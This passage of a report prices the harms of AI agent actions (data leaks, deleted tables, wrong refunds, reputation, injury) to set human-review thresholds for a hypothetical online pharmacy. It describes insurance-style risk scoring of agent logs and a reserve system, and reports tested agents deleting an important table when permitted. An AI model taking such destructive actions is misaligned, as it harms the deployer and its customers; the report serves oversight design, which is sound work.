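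The first figure can give a rough price. Suppose a developer costs $800 a day, produces output worth that much, and answers 100 approval requests a day. If the requests explain the whole 25% difference in output, removing them adds $200 a day, or $2 per request. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 25% probably reflects which developers chose the mode, and an extra code change may be worth less than the average one.

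## Pricing data breaches and privacy violations

For leaked records, the harm price in the review rule is usually a published cost per record multiplied by the number of records exposed. This method works badly for very small and very large leaks, and an agent will mostly cause very small ones. Published costs also include only what a breach costs the organisation, so pricing the losses of the people in the records requires other evidence, such as court awards and experiments.

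### IBM's average breach

The best-known figures come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. IBM (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million across 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists averages of $11.5 million for the United States and $6.64 million for health care, the industry with the highest average.

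The researchers interview staff at each organisation, identify what the organisation did because of the breach, and assign a cost to each activity. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) groups the activities under four headings:

- detection and escalation, such as forensic investigation and crisis management;
- notification of customers and regulators;
- response after the breach, including help desks, credit monitoring, legal fees and fines;
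- lost business, including downtime and customers who leave.

Detection, escalation and lost business made up about $3.18 million of the 2026 average cost of a data breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

These are estimates by people who worked on the breach, not audited accounts. In the 2025 report, IBM says the sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and that it probably favours organisations with mature security programmes. Only about a dozen of the 600 organisations (2%) were in health care, a category that covers hospitals and clinics. An online pharmacy would probably count as retail, so it should not use the health care average just because its records are medical.

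The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. Breaches in the 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). That range excludes both a leak of one customer's file and a leak of all 200,000 of the pharmacy's records.

IBM's 2026 announcement gives a cost per breach but no cost per record. The 2025 edition gave both, and Security Management reports a figure of $166 for a customer record, apparently for breaches involving AI tools that staff used without approval. An average cost per record can still be calculated where IBM publishes breach sizes. For Canada, IBM reports an average cost of CA$7.11 million and an average size of 28,500 records, or about CA$249 per record. But IBM warned in its 2025 report against applying its cost per record to breaches of millions of records, because no breach in the sample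 was nearly that large.

### Why multiplying by records fails

Much of the cost of a breach does not depend on how many records it exposes. Suppose an investigation and legal advice cost $100,000, and notifying the person behind each record costs another $10. The cost per record is then about $10,000 for a breach of ten records, $20 for 10,000 records, and $10.50 for 200,000 records. A single price per record from the middle of this range would be much too low for the smallest breach and too high for the largest.

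Published averages of the cost per record depend heavily on which breaches a study includes. *The hotly disputed black magic of data breach cost estimates* (Dissent, 2015), a blog repost of a Fortune article, puts the cost of a stolen customer record between $0.58 and $201. A sample with a few enormous breaches will give a per-record figure near the bottom of that range, even if every breach in it was expensive.

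The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies cyber losses, has argued for years against pricing breaches at a flat rate per record. Its *IRIS 20/20* (2020) calls the method "flat-out wrong" and calculates that it overestimated losses by a total of $1.7 trillion. Most of that total comes from huge breaches, but the method also underestimates losses from small ones. Those underestimates matter more for approval gates because they would let risky actions through.

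### Fitting a curve

A better method is to estimate how total cost changes with the number of records. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* compares several attempts to do this with Ponemon's data. A flat price explained 13% of the variation in cost in 2013 and only 2% in 2014. A straight line with a fixed cost did better, explaining 29% and 24%. For 2014, the line was

cost = $2,862,000 + $103 × records.

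Jay Jacobs, a security data scientist, took logarithms of both cost and records in Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach* (2014). His regression, which explained about half of the variation, was

ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records),

or equivalently, cost ≈ $2,165 × records^0.76. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of records raises the cost by about 69% instead of 100%.

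| Records | Flat price of $166 | Straight line (2014) | Jacobs's curve | Cost per record on Jacobs's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,660 | $2.86 million | $12,500 | $1,246 |
| 10,000 | $1.66 million | $3.89 million | $2.37 million | $237 |
| 200,000 | $33.2 million | $23.5 million | $23.1 million | $116 |

The flat price and Jacobs's curve agree at about 44,000 records. At ten records, the curve gives more than seven times the cost that the flat price does. The straight line gives $2.86 million for ten records, which is far too high, since few companies would spend that much on such a small leak. The line's fixed cost serves only to make it fit breaches of thousands of records.

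Jacobs's curve is more plausible for small leaks, but it isn't based on data there either. For one record it gives $2,165, which is close to the $2,000 assumed for the pharmacy, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support either figure. The curve's general level still seems about right. At 28,500 records, the size of the average Canadian breach, it gives about $5.3 million, close to IBM's latest worldwide average.

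Because the curve uses logarithms, it estimates the typical cost at each size rather than the average, and anyone using it for an approval gate should also correct for this. If the natural logarithms of actual costs have a standard deviation of 1 around the curve, the average cost is about 65% higher than the curve's estimate.

In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky analysed 12,000 incidents from a different dataset and found a median cost of about $200,000, as eWeek reports, far below IBM's average. In his regression, a breach with 10% more records cost about 3% more, compared with 7.5% on Jacobs's curve. Enlarging an export from 10,000 to 200,000 records therefore multiplies the cost by almost ten on Jacobs's curve, but by only about 2.4 on Romanosky's estimate.

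### Losses from public records and insurance claims

The Cyentia Institute recommends using the number of records to estimate the probability of a large loss. Duo, a security company, reports that by this method a leak of 1,000 records has a 6% chance of costing more than $10 million. Those cases alone add at least $600,000 to the expected loss, while the flat price of $166 per record would put the whole leak at $166,000.

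The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) gives more recent losses from incidents that became public. From 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, the average was $14 million, and one incident in 20 cost more than $32 million. These figures mostly cover direct costs, so the full losses were probably higher. Among organisations with less than $100 million in revenue, the median was $357,000 and one incident in 20 cost more than $9.1 million. If those losses follow a log-normal distribution, their average is about $2.5 million, seven times the median.

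Losses also vary by type of incident. By 2024, the median loss was $6,900 for accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders, and $3.2 million for ransomware. One in ten incidents in the first group still cost more than $1.6 million. That group's median was $150,200 in 2008, and the institute suggests that it fell because new laws forced organisations to report even minor leaks, which would lower the median without any leak becoming cheaper.

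Insurance claims include many incidents that never made the news. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 38,181 American claims with recorded losses. The median loss was $83,000, and a tenth of the losses exceeded $920,000. For businesses with less than $25 million in revenue, the median was about $38,000. If the pharmacy's 200,000 customers spend an average of $100 a year, its revenue is $20 million, which puts it in this group.

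Verizon withholds the average, partly so that language models will not repeat it, and says only that it has seven figures. That is too vague to use as a harm price. Verizon calls its numbers a floor because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation. But the study also excludes claims too small for the insurer to pay anything, which makes the typical incident look more expensive than it is.

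### One file sent to one person

An agent's most common privacy error is probably sending one customer's record to one wrong person. None of these sources covers that error well. The smallest breach in IBM's data has thousands of records, public databases contain only reported incidents, and a small mistake usually costs less than an insurance deductible. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, classes at most 3% of each year's claims as non-criminal.

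The pharmacy can still use IBM's method and price each activity itself. The earlier estimate of $400 in staff time covers six hours and 40 minutes at $60 an hour. Staff might spend one hour tracing the file, one asking the recipient to delete it, two assessing the risk, one writing to the customer, and the rest finding out what went wrong. The figure could be lower, since the cheapest incident response in Verizon's data cost $82.

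The law can make costs jump when a breach reaches a particular size. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a covered pharmacy must generally notify the patient even if only one record leaks, unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It can report breaches affecting fewer than 500 people to the federal health department once a year, but it must report larger ones within 60 days and may also have to notify the local media. Splitting large exports into batches of fewer than 500 records would limit the damage from any one mistake.

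Legal claims are harder to price because most leaks lead to none. Verizon found liability costs in 6.4% of all insurance claims and about 18% of retail ones, with a median of about $22,000 when they occurred. The pharmacy earlier assumed that one opened file in ten leads to legal claims and lost business averaging $16,000. That is similar to Verizon's figures, but it may be too high for a single file, since insured incidents are usually larger.

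### What courts award

Court awards give a price for the customer's own loss. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim for non-material damage such as distress. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the claimant must have suffered damage beyond the violation itself, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The court has also held that this compensation should make up for the harm and not punish the company, so European awards are more useful for pricing than awards that include an amount for deterrence.

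The European case *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024) closely resembles sending a file to the wrong person. Staff at an electronics shop gave a customer's paperwork, including his income and bank details, to someone who had jumped the queue, and got it back within about half an hour. The Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse does not justify compensation if the risk is purely hypothetical because nobody read the data. The pharmacy can reflect this by applying the harm price only to files that a stranger opens, as in the earlier examples.

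In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400. He had used a "Sign in with Facebook" link on a Commission login page, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. The court found that this left him uncertain about how his data would be used. He had asked for €400, so the award does not show whether the court would have given more.

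Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a lower figure in November 2024. Outsiders had exploited a contact search feature on Facebook to collect data on about 533 million users, and the data appeared online in 2021. The court held that losing control of personal data is itself damage, even without proof of misuse or particular distress, and suggested that about €100 could be adequate for that loss alone. The data in both cases was much less sensitive than a list of prescriptions, so these amounts are probably low for the pharmacy.

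American settlements vary far more. After a 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of about 147 million people, the company agreed to provide up to $425 million for them, or about $2.90 each. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash, but the original pool of $31 million would have covered only 248,000 full payments. Also in 2017, the health insurer Aetna mailed letters about HIV medication to about 12,000 people in envelopes whose windows revealed the subject. It settled for about $17 million, or roughly $1,400 per person before legal fees, and most of those affected were due at least $500.

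A settlement reflects the chance that the claimants would have lost in court and what they would accept to avoid a trial. Equifax's $2.90 is therefore a poor measure of what an average victim lost. Aetna's figure is more useful here because people living with or near the recipients could learn something specific and damaging from the envelope. A stranger who opens one pharmacy file learns something similar, but may not know the customer.

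### What people will pay for privacy

Most privacy losses never reach a court, so researchers have also asked people to trade privacy for money. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein offered gift cards to mall shoppers. One card was anonymous and worth $10. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name.

Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could exchange it for the $12 one. About 52% kept the $10 card, so they would not give up their anonymity for $2. Others received the $12 card and could exchange it for the $10 one. Only about 10% did, so few people would pay $2 to gain the same anonymity. The two groups differed only in which card they started with.

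The experiment used real money, but it shows only how many people valued a minor kind of privacy at more or less than $2. Winegar and Sunstein surveyed about 2,400 Americans and asked for dollar amounts (*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, 2019). The median person would pay $5 a month ($60 a year) to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month ($960 a year) to give access to it.

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept can differ because people can only pay what they can afford but can demand any amount, though this is unlikely to explain a factor of 16 when the smaller amount is $5 a month. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The gap may be larger for privacy because it has no close substitute, and a customer whose diagnosis becomes known cannot pay to make it secret again. Some people may name a large sum because they object to selling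 their data at all, or because they cannot guess what a company would do with it.

If people really suffer more from losing privacy than they would benefit from gaining it, the pharmacy should use willingness to accept, because its customers already have a right to confidentiality and a leak takes that away. If the $80 is mostly protest or guesswork, using it would overstate the harm. The lower figure is also defensible when customers pay for the reviews through higher prices, since they may not want to buy that much protection.

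Both studies priced ongoing access by companies, which most people already tolerate, rather than the harm of an actual leak. The pharmacy needs a price for a stranger reading a list of medicines. A reasonable approach is to give most weight to awards and settlements in similar cases and use the experiments to check the order of magnitude. Whether privacy should have a price at all is a separate question, which belongs with other harms that are hard to price.

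### Prices for the pharmacy's records

The table below gives the cost of a stranger opening one customer's file. It includes the customer's full loss, so adding any compensation the pharmacy pays her would count the same loss twice. It also excludes revenue lost when customers move to another pharmacy, though the high figure may include some. The thresholds assume a $4 review that catches half of harmful actions.

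| One opened file | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's costs | $200 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Customer's loss | $100 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Harm price | $300 | $1,500 | $8,500 |
| Review threshold | 2.7% | 0.53% | 0.09% |

The low price depends on the recipient deleting the file when asked, which keeps staff time on the case to a little over three hours. The customer's $100 is close to the German court's figure for loss of control alone.

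The central price includes the earlier $400 in staff time, an average of $600 for legal advice and dealing with regulators, and $500 for the customer. The customer's $500 is close to the award in *Bindl* and to the minimum payment for most people in the Aetna settlement, and it lies between the yearly amounts of $60 and $960 from Winegar and Sunstein's survey. Adding the $500 in lost profit assumed earlier would raise the total from $1,500 to $2,000.

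The high price applies when the file reveals something like HIV or psychiatric treatment, or when the recipient knows the customer. The $7,000 is close to the Cyentia Institute's median for accidental disclosures and insider misuse, and the $1,500 is slightly more than Aetna's settlement per person. If the pharmacy's software can recognise sensitive medicines, it should price those files separately instead of using one average for all files.

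These figures change one earlier result. The household export needed a review because a leak was assumed to cost each of the three people $1,500. At $500 each, the harm price, including lost profit, falls from $6,000 to $3,000. A review then prevents $3 of expected loss, less than the $4 it costs.

For larger leaks, the pharmacy has to treat the two kinds of loss differently. Its own costs rise more slowly than the number of records because part of the cost is fixed. The customers' total loss is the loss per person multiplied by the number of people, although the loss per person may be smaller in a large leak because a stranger who receives 10,000 files is unlikely to read most of them. At $100 each, the customers' losses come to $1 million. The pharmacy's costs are about $2.4 million by Jacobs's curve, for a total of $3.4 million.

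| All 200,000 records | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy's costs | $2.5 million | $10 million | $23 million |
| Customers' losses | $0.6 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Harm price | $3.1 million | $30 million | $123 million |

The pharmacy's low figure is the average implied by the Cyentia Institute's data on smaller organisations, and its high figure comes from Jacobs's curve. The central figure lies between that curve's estimate and $5.7 million, which comes from starting at $2.4 million for 10,000 records and applying Romanosky's slower growth. For the customers, the low figure uses Equifax's roughly $3 per person, and the central figure uses $100. The high figure uses $500, which assumes the records appear online where employers and neighbours can search them. The pharmacy's costs already include some lost business, so it should not add a separate price for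 customers who leave.

The high price is about 40 times the low one, but the range hardly affects the decision. Even at $3.1 million, a $4 review that catches half of harmful exports is worth its cost if the chance of a leak is above about one in 390,000. A deployer is unlikely to have enough records of past exports to show that the risk is lower, so the pharmacy should send every export of the full database to a human.

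## Pricing operational losses and reputational damage

When an agent deletes data, interrupts a service or pays the wrong person, most of the cost is staff time and lost sales, which a deployer can estimate from its own records. Reputational damage is harder to price, because the main evidence comes from share prices and the published results conflict.

### From a tool call to a sum of money

A tool call is the instruction an agent sends to another piece of software. From the call and the agent's permissions, the pharmacy can work out which records, systems or accounts the action can change. It then needs to know whether staff could undo the change, how long that would take, and what the business would lose in the meantime. The harm price is

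L = recovery labour + money or data lost for good + lost profit + losses to customers.

Lost profit is smaller than lost revenue, because the pharmacy still has the medicine it did not sell.

Few outside figures exist for these items. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, notes that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs. It suggests extrapolating from similar incidents without AI. This should work well for deletions, since restoring a backup takes as long after an agent's mistake as after an employee's. For the upper end of the range, the report recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The pharmacy could run such tests on a copy of its database.

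### Deleting the pharmacy's order table

Suppose an employee asks the agent to remove an old archive, and the agent instead deletes the table of 3,000 open orders. The pharmacy's assumed $20 million in annual revenue comes from 400,000 orders of $50, or about 110 orders an hour over a ten-hour day. Those orders bring in about $5,500 an hour, of which 20%, or $1,100, remains after the cost of medicine and delivery. If half the customers who find the site down come back later, each hour offline costs about $550 in lost profit.

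The latest backup is four hours old, so it lacks about 440 orders. Staff can rebuild each missing order from payment records in five minutes, at a cost of $5.

| Cost | Backup works | Backup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers at $100 an hour each | $1,200 (6 hours) | $8,000 (40 hours) |
| Rebuilding orders at $5 each | $2,200 (440 orders) | $15,000 (3,000 orders) |
| Lost profit at $550 an hour | $1,650 (3 hours) | $11,000 (20 hours) |
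| Late orders at $10 each | $2,000 (200 orders) | $30,000 (3,000 orders) |
| Total | $7,050 | $64,000 |

If backups work 95% of the time, the average cost is about $9,900. Reviewing a database write takes six minutes and costs $7, including the user's wait. If the reviewer catches half of harmful actions, review is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 0.14%. Ignoring the cases where backups fail would raise this threshold to 0.20%.

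The table excludes injuries. If each late order also carries the $40 in expected injury costs assumed earlier, the average rises to about $23,500 and the threshold falls to 0.06%. Late medicine then makes up about 70% of the price.

The pharmacy can also make deletions easier to undo, for example by having the software hide a deleted table for 30 days before erasing it. Recovery might then take one engineer half an hour while the site is offline, and cost $325 in total. For a deletion with a 0.2% chance of hitting the wrong table, this change saves about $19 on average. A review would prevent about $10 in losses and cost $7.

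### Outages and wrong payments

An outage without any deletion involves the same costs. One hour offline during the day costs $750, made up of $550 in lost profit and $200 for two engineers. The cost jumps if the outage continues past the courier's collection time, because every order still waiting to be packed arrives a day late.

A wrong payment costs the pharmacy the money it fails to recover plus the staff time spent on the mistake. Suppose the agent pays a $50 refund twice, half of customers return the extra money, and each case takes ten minutes of staff time, worth $10. The average cost is then $25 in lost money plus $10 in staff time, or $35. A $4 review that catches half of such errors is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 23%, so the pharmacy should rarely check a single small refund. But the same error repeated for 1,000 customers overnight would cost $35,000,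 so the software should also price the running total.

### Calculating losses from an agent's log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way for insurers to calculate expected losses from the log of an agent's actions. Fixed rules, with no language model as judge, rate each action on five dimensions:

- irreversibility (α), from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion;
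- blast radius (β), the number of files, records, services or outside parties affected;
- uncertainty (γ), how unsure the agent is about the action;
- temporal position (δ), when the action comes in the run;
- attribution (ε), how clearly the log shows that the agent caused a loss.

The risk score of an action is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε),

where the weights w depend on the type of work and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that is fully reversible scores zero. A deletion with a way to restore the data has an α of 0.70.

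The score for the whole run, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions. The probability of a loss is then p = σ(6R − 3), and the expected insurance claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the policy limit, ρ the share the customer bears, and v a discount for uncertain attribution. E is the average over possible losses.

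In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent edits a program that reads dates, then runs a migration on a live database without a trial run, overwriting records. The migration has a risk score of 0.621, the edit has a score of 0.081, and the other eight actions score zero. Xu and colleagues calculate a 22.1% probability of loss, which gives an expected loss of $6,453 with $29,200 at stake. However, they use only the highest score, while their formula calls for the average of the two highest. That average gives a probability of about 13% and an expected loss of about $3,800. The example triggers an alert at 15%, so the corrected probability would not trigger one.

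Their rule for intervening is close to the review rule. A human should step in when doing so is expected to reduce the claim by at least as much as it adds in cost. It differs because a claim excludes losses below the deductible and above the limit. Under their default terms, a software company with $35,000 in exposed assets has a $1,750 deductible, so a $1,500 loss counts as zero. A deployer setting an approval gate should use the full loss instead.

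### How far to trust the insurance figures

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on 25,000 simulated episodes. Charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700, while pricing from the logs reduced it to $569. This result was likely because the simulation drew a true failure probability for each episode and then generated most of the action ratings from that probability, with some noise.

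In a harder test on 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the method ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak basis for estimating p, and a failed coding task does not necessarily cause a financial loss.

On 1,000 real coding logs, the intervention rule cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100.

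| Policy | Share of episodes with an intervention | Average of the worst 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on all deletions, database actions and financial actions | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when the avoided claim exceeds the cost | 18.8% | About $3,100 |

The comparison supports choosing which actions to review by expected loss instead of by type of tool. But the logs contain only the agents' actions. The researchers calculated the losses with their own formulas and assumed how much of each loss an intervention would prevent, so nobody has observed the 72% reduction in practice.

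An expert audited 300 of these logs and accepted 295 suggested labels unchanged. The expert gave the reasoning behind the losses a clear "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

The main dollar figures are assumptions:

| Type of task | Average loss per claim | Chance of a claim per episode |
|---|---|---|
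| Financial | $501,000 | 15% |
| Coding | $24,300 | 12% |
| Web and customer support | $13,400 | 10% |
| Documents | $4,100 | 7% |

The asset values, deductibles, limits and review costs ($20 to $220) are also assumptions, although wage data informed the review costs. To check the scale of the losses, the researchers collected 31 public incidents, with losses ranging from $812 in a ruling over an Air Canada chatbot to a projected $2.3 billion for the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a medical payments company. Most of the incidents did not involve AI agents, and some amounts are companies' own claims.

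A further 500 tests varied the losses, intervention costs and action classifications within set limits and compared the policies again. The paper describes this as a sensitivity analysis, not a guarantee. Such tests can show whether one policy still beats another when these inputs are moderately wrong, but not whether $24,300 is the right price for a coding failure.

The pharmacy should therefore not copy the probabilities or the prices. The default formula gives an agent that has only read files a 4.7% chance of failure, more than 150 times the 0.03% assumed for the pharmacy's ordinary actions. The ratings may still help with a first sorting of actions. In the simulation, irreversibility and blast radius alone ranked risks almost as well as all five dimensions.

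### Charging each action against a reserve

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes giving an agent a fixed reserve and charging each risky action a toll against it. The toll is a cautious estimate of the extra loss the action could cause compared with a safer substitute. If the remaining reserve covers the toll, the action goes ahead.

The system sorts actions into seven classes. Reading, adding data and small payments carry no toll. When the reserve is too small for one of the other four, the software uses a substitute:

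| Class | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Changing existing data | Show the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Record the proposal in a log |
| Large payment | Draft it for human approval |
| Commitment to an outsider | Send it to a human |

Chen tested the system with three language models on two database tasks. With a reserve of 500 units, it prevented every modelled loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted an important table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The larger reserve covered the deletion's toll of about 6,400 units, so the system allowed it.

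That toll is nearly five times the modelled loss of $1,350, because the reserve has to cover losses with high probability and not just on average. Using it as the harm price would lower the review threshold almost fivefold. The toll system also leaves out the cost of a review, and it could allow a deletion in the morning but block the same deletion in the afternoon because other actions had used up the reserve. It is better suited to capping total exposure when a deployer could not survive a large loss. Chen does not cover privacy losses.

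The most useful test of a price list is how it handles split payments. A $500 refund carried a toll of 675 units, so a reserve of 500 blocked it. In an earlier version of the rules, ten $50 coupons passed without any toll, although they also cost $500. Chen fixed this by adding up a customer's payments over a period and charging a toll of 1.5 units for each dollar of the total above $50. The pharmacy can likewise base its approval decision on the total paid to a customer.

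### Estimating reputation from share prices

Economists often estimate reputational damage with an event study of how a company's share price responds to bad news. They use earlier data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, predict its return over the days around the news, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. They then multiply the abnormal return by the company's market value to get the total loss to shareholders, and subtract the direct losses to estimate the damage to reputation.

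Suppose a company worth $2 billion loses 3% of its value in the three days after a breach, when market movements would predict a 1.2% fall. The abnormal return is −1.8%, or −$36 million. If investors expect $20 million in fines, repairs and compensation, the reputational loss is $16 million. A single case like this is weak evidence, because a share that normally moves by about 2% a day will ordinarily move by around 3.5% over three days, or $69 million for this company. Researchers therefore average over many events, but even then the method cannot detect the effect of one misdirected file.

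The results for cyber incidents are mixed. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint with data from 2012 to 2022, finds no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market. Unlike earlier work, it adjusts for the extra volatility around incidents and for the tendency of share prices to move together. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, find worse stock market reactions for companies from which society expects more privacy. Both results could be right if most incidents have little effect but some industries, probably including pharmacies, suffer more.

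Song, Deng and Wang (*Are companies better off with AI?*, 2024) studied 120 AI failure events at listed companies and found a negative effect on company value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, and a three-day loss of 0.13% for the financial industry. That study's sample had only five companies, so one or two collapses could account for most of the −21.04% average. The result is also weak evidence about banks' ordinary operational losses, such as failed payments or fraud.

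Evidence on recent AI incidents is even thinner. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with companies' securities filings but leaves the link to share prices for future research. Other AI news can also distort estimates of how an incident affects share prices. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes falls in the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer after an Anthropic announcement about legal software. If one of these companies had suffered an AI failure that day, an event study could have wrongly attributed the fall in its shares to the failure.

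### Objections to share-price estimates

A fall in the share price over a few days may reverse, or the damage may last much longer than the study period. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calculates that the Boeing 737's share of combined deliveries with the Airbus A320 family fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020, and recovered only to 31% by 2024. Reputation explains only part of this, since Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX for much of the period.

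Damage can also spread to competitors. The same paper cites an estimate that Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost other German carmakers the equivalent of 34.6% of their annual US sales, or 23.5% after allowing for customers who switched to them from Volkswagen. An event study that used those carmakers as its benchmark would understate Volkswagen's own loss.

Double counting is the most serious problem for a price list. Share prices fall partly because investors expect fewer sales, so a deployer should not add a reputational loss from an event study to a separate estimate of lost customers. It also should not add that estimate to IBM's breach totals, which already include lost business.

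The pharmacy has no share price, and a percentage from listed companies helps little. If its owners could sell it for $10 million, the −21% result would imply a loss of $2.1 million before subtracting direct costs, while the cyber preprint would be consistent with no loss. Anecdotes do not settle the amount either. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) puts Air Canada's refund liability in the chatbot case at US$482 and asserts that the incident significantly weakened public trust, but does not price the lost trust.

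An unlisted company can instead estimate how many customers will leave. The pharmacy's average customer spends $100 a year, of which $20 is profit. Losing one for five years costs $100, ignoring interest. The pharmacy can compare cancellations among affected customers with those among similar customers who had no problem, and keep measuring until the difference disappears.

### Price ranges for the pharmacy

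All the figures below are assumptions, and they exclude injuries.

| Item | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted order table | $325 | $9,900 | $64,000 |
| One-hour outage | $200 | $750 | $3,400 |
| Duplicate $50 refund | $10 | $35 | $60 |
| Reputation, private error | $0 | $50 | $500 |
| Reputation, public incident | $4,000 | $160,000 | $2 million |

The low price for an outage covers two engineers working at night. The high price is for an outage during an hour with twice the usual sales, when no customers return later and 100 orders miss the courier.

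For a private error, the central price is based on half of the affected customers leaving for five years. The $500 in lost profit assumed earlier for a leaked file equals the loss from five customers leaving, which seems high unless the victim tells other people. For a public incident, the low price is based on 0.1% of customers leaving for one year, the central price on 2% leaving for two years, and the high price on 10% leaving for five years.

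If one private error in 1,000 becomes public, the central reputational price is $50 + $160, or $210 per error. Adding this to the $1,500 central price of a leaked file gives $1,710, which lowers the threshold for a $4 review from 0.53% to 0.47%. The pharmacy still needs to review only its 500 riskier actions, not the other 9,500. If the pharmacy counts everyone's losses and not only its own, the reputational price should be lower, because rivals gain some of the business it loses.

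## Pricing injury and death

The examples so far assume that an injury costs $200,000, and they leave out deaths. Governments have long had to price both to decide how much to spend on making roads, workplaces and products safer. They usually use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death.

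### What the value of a statistical life measures

Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Removing the hazard prevents one death on average. The group would pay 10,000 × $1,420 in total, so the VSL is $14.2 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in their risk, $1,420 / 0.0001, gives the same figure.

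The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million.

The VSL is a price for small risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* stresses that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. The calculation also assumes that people would pay twice as much to remove twice the risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* warns that this assumption fails when the payment becomes a substantial part of someone's income. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a person would have to pay $142,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which most people could not afford.

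The pharmacy can therefore use the VSL to price an order change with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, but should not use it to decide whether to send a driver after a parcel that it knows contains the wrong heart medicine.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts priced a death at the victim's expected earnings, which would make the price of a retired customer's death close to zero.

### Estimating the value from wages and surveys

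Most of the evidence comes from wages. Employers usually have to pay more for dangerous work, so economists collect data on many jobs and estimate an equation such as

annual wage = a + b × annual risk of death + effects of education, experience and other factors.

The coefficient b is the VSL. Suppose two warehouse jobs are alike except that one has an extra risk of death of 4 in 100,000 a year and pays $568 more a year. Workers who take the riskier job accept $568 for an extra risk of 0.00004, which implies a VSL of $568 / 0.00004, or $14.2 million.

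The US Department of Transportation identified 15 wage studies that used a complete national count of fatal workplace injuries, and kept the nine it considered usable for the general population. Their estimates of the value of a statistical life averaged $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. Putnam and Coes (2021) explain in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* that the department has since updated this average for prices and incomes without changing the method.

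Purchases of safety equipment are another source of evidence. If a cyclist pays $40 for a helmet, economists learn that it was worth at least $40 to her, but it might have been worth $400, and she may have valued its colour as well as its protection. Car purchases give better evidence because buyers can choose among several safety features at different prices.

In surveys, researchers describe a risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. Surveys can cover risks that have no market price and give every respondent the same information. But the answers are hypothetical, and they often don't rise in proportion to the reduction in risk. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death but only $150 to remove a 2 in 100,000 risk, the first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and the second implies $7.5 million.

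### Weaknesses in the estimates

People who mind danger least are more likely to take dangerous jobs, and employers can attract them with a small bonus, so their wages may understate what an average pharmacy customer would pay for safety. Dangerous jobs may also be dirty or noisy, in which case part of the extra pay is for those conditions and the estimate is too high. Some newer studies remove differences between workers by comparing the same person in different jobs, but people who change jobs may still not be typical of pharmacy customers. All wage studies also assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

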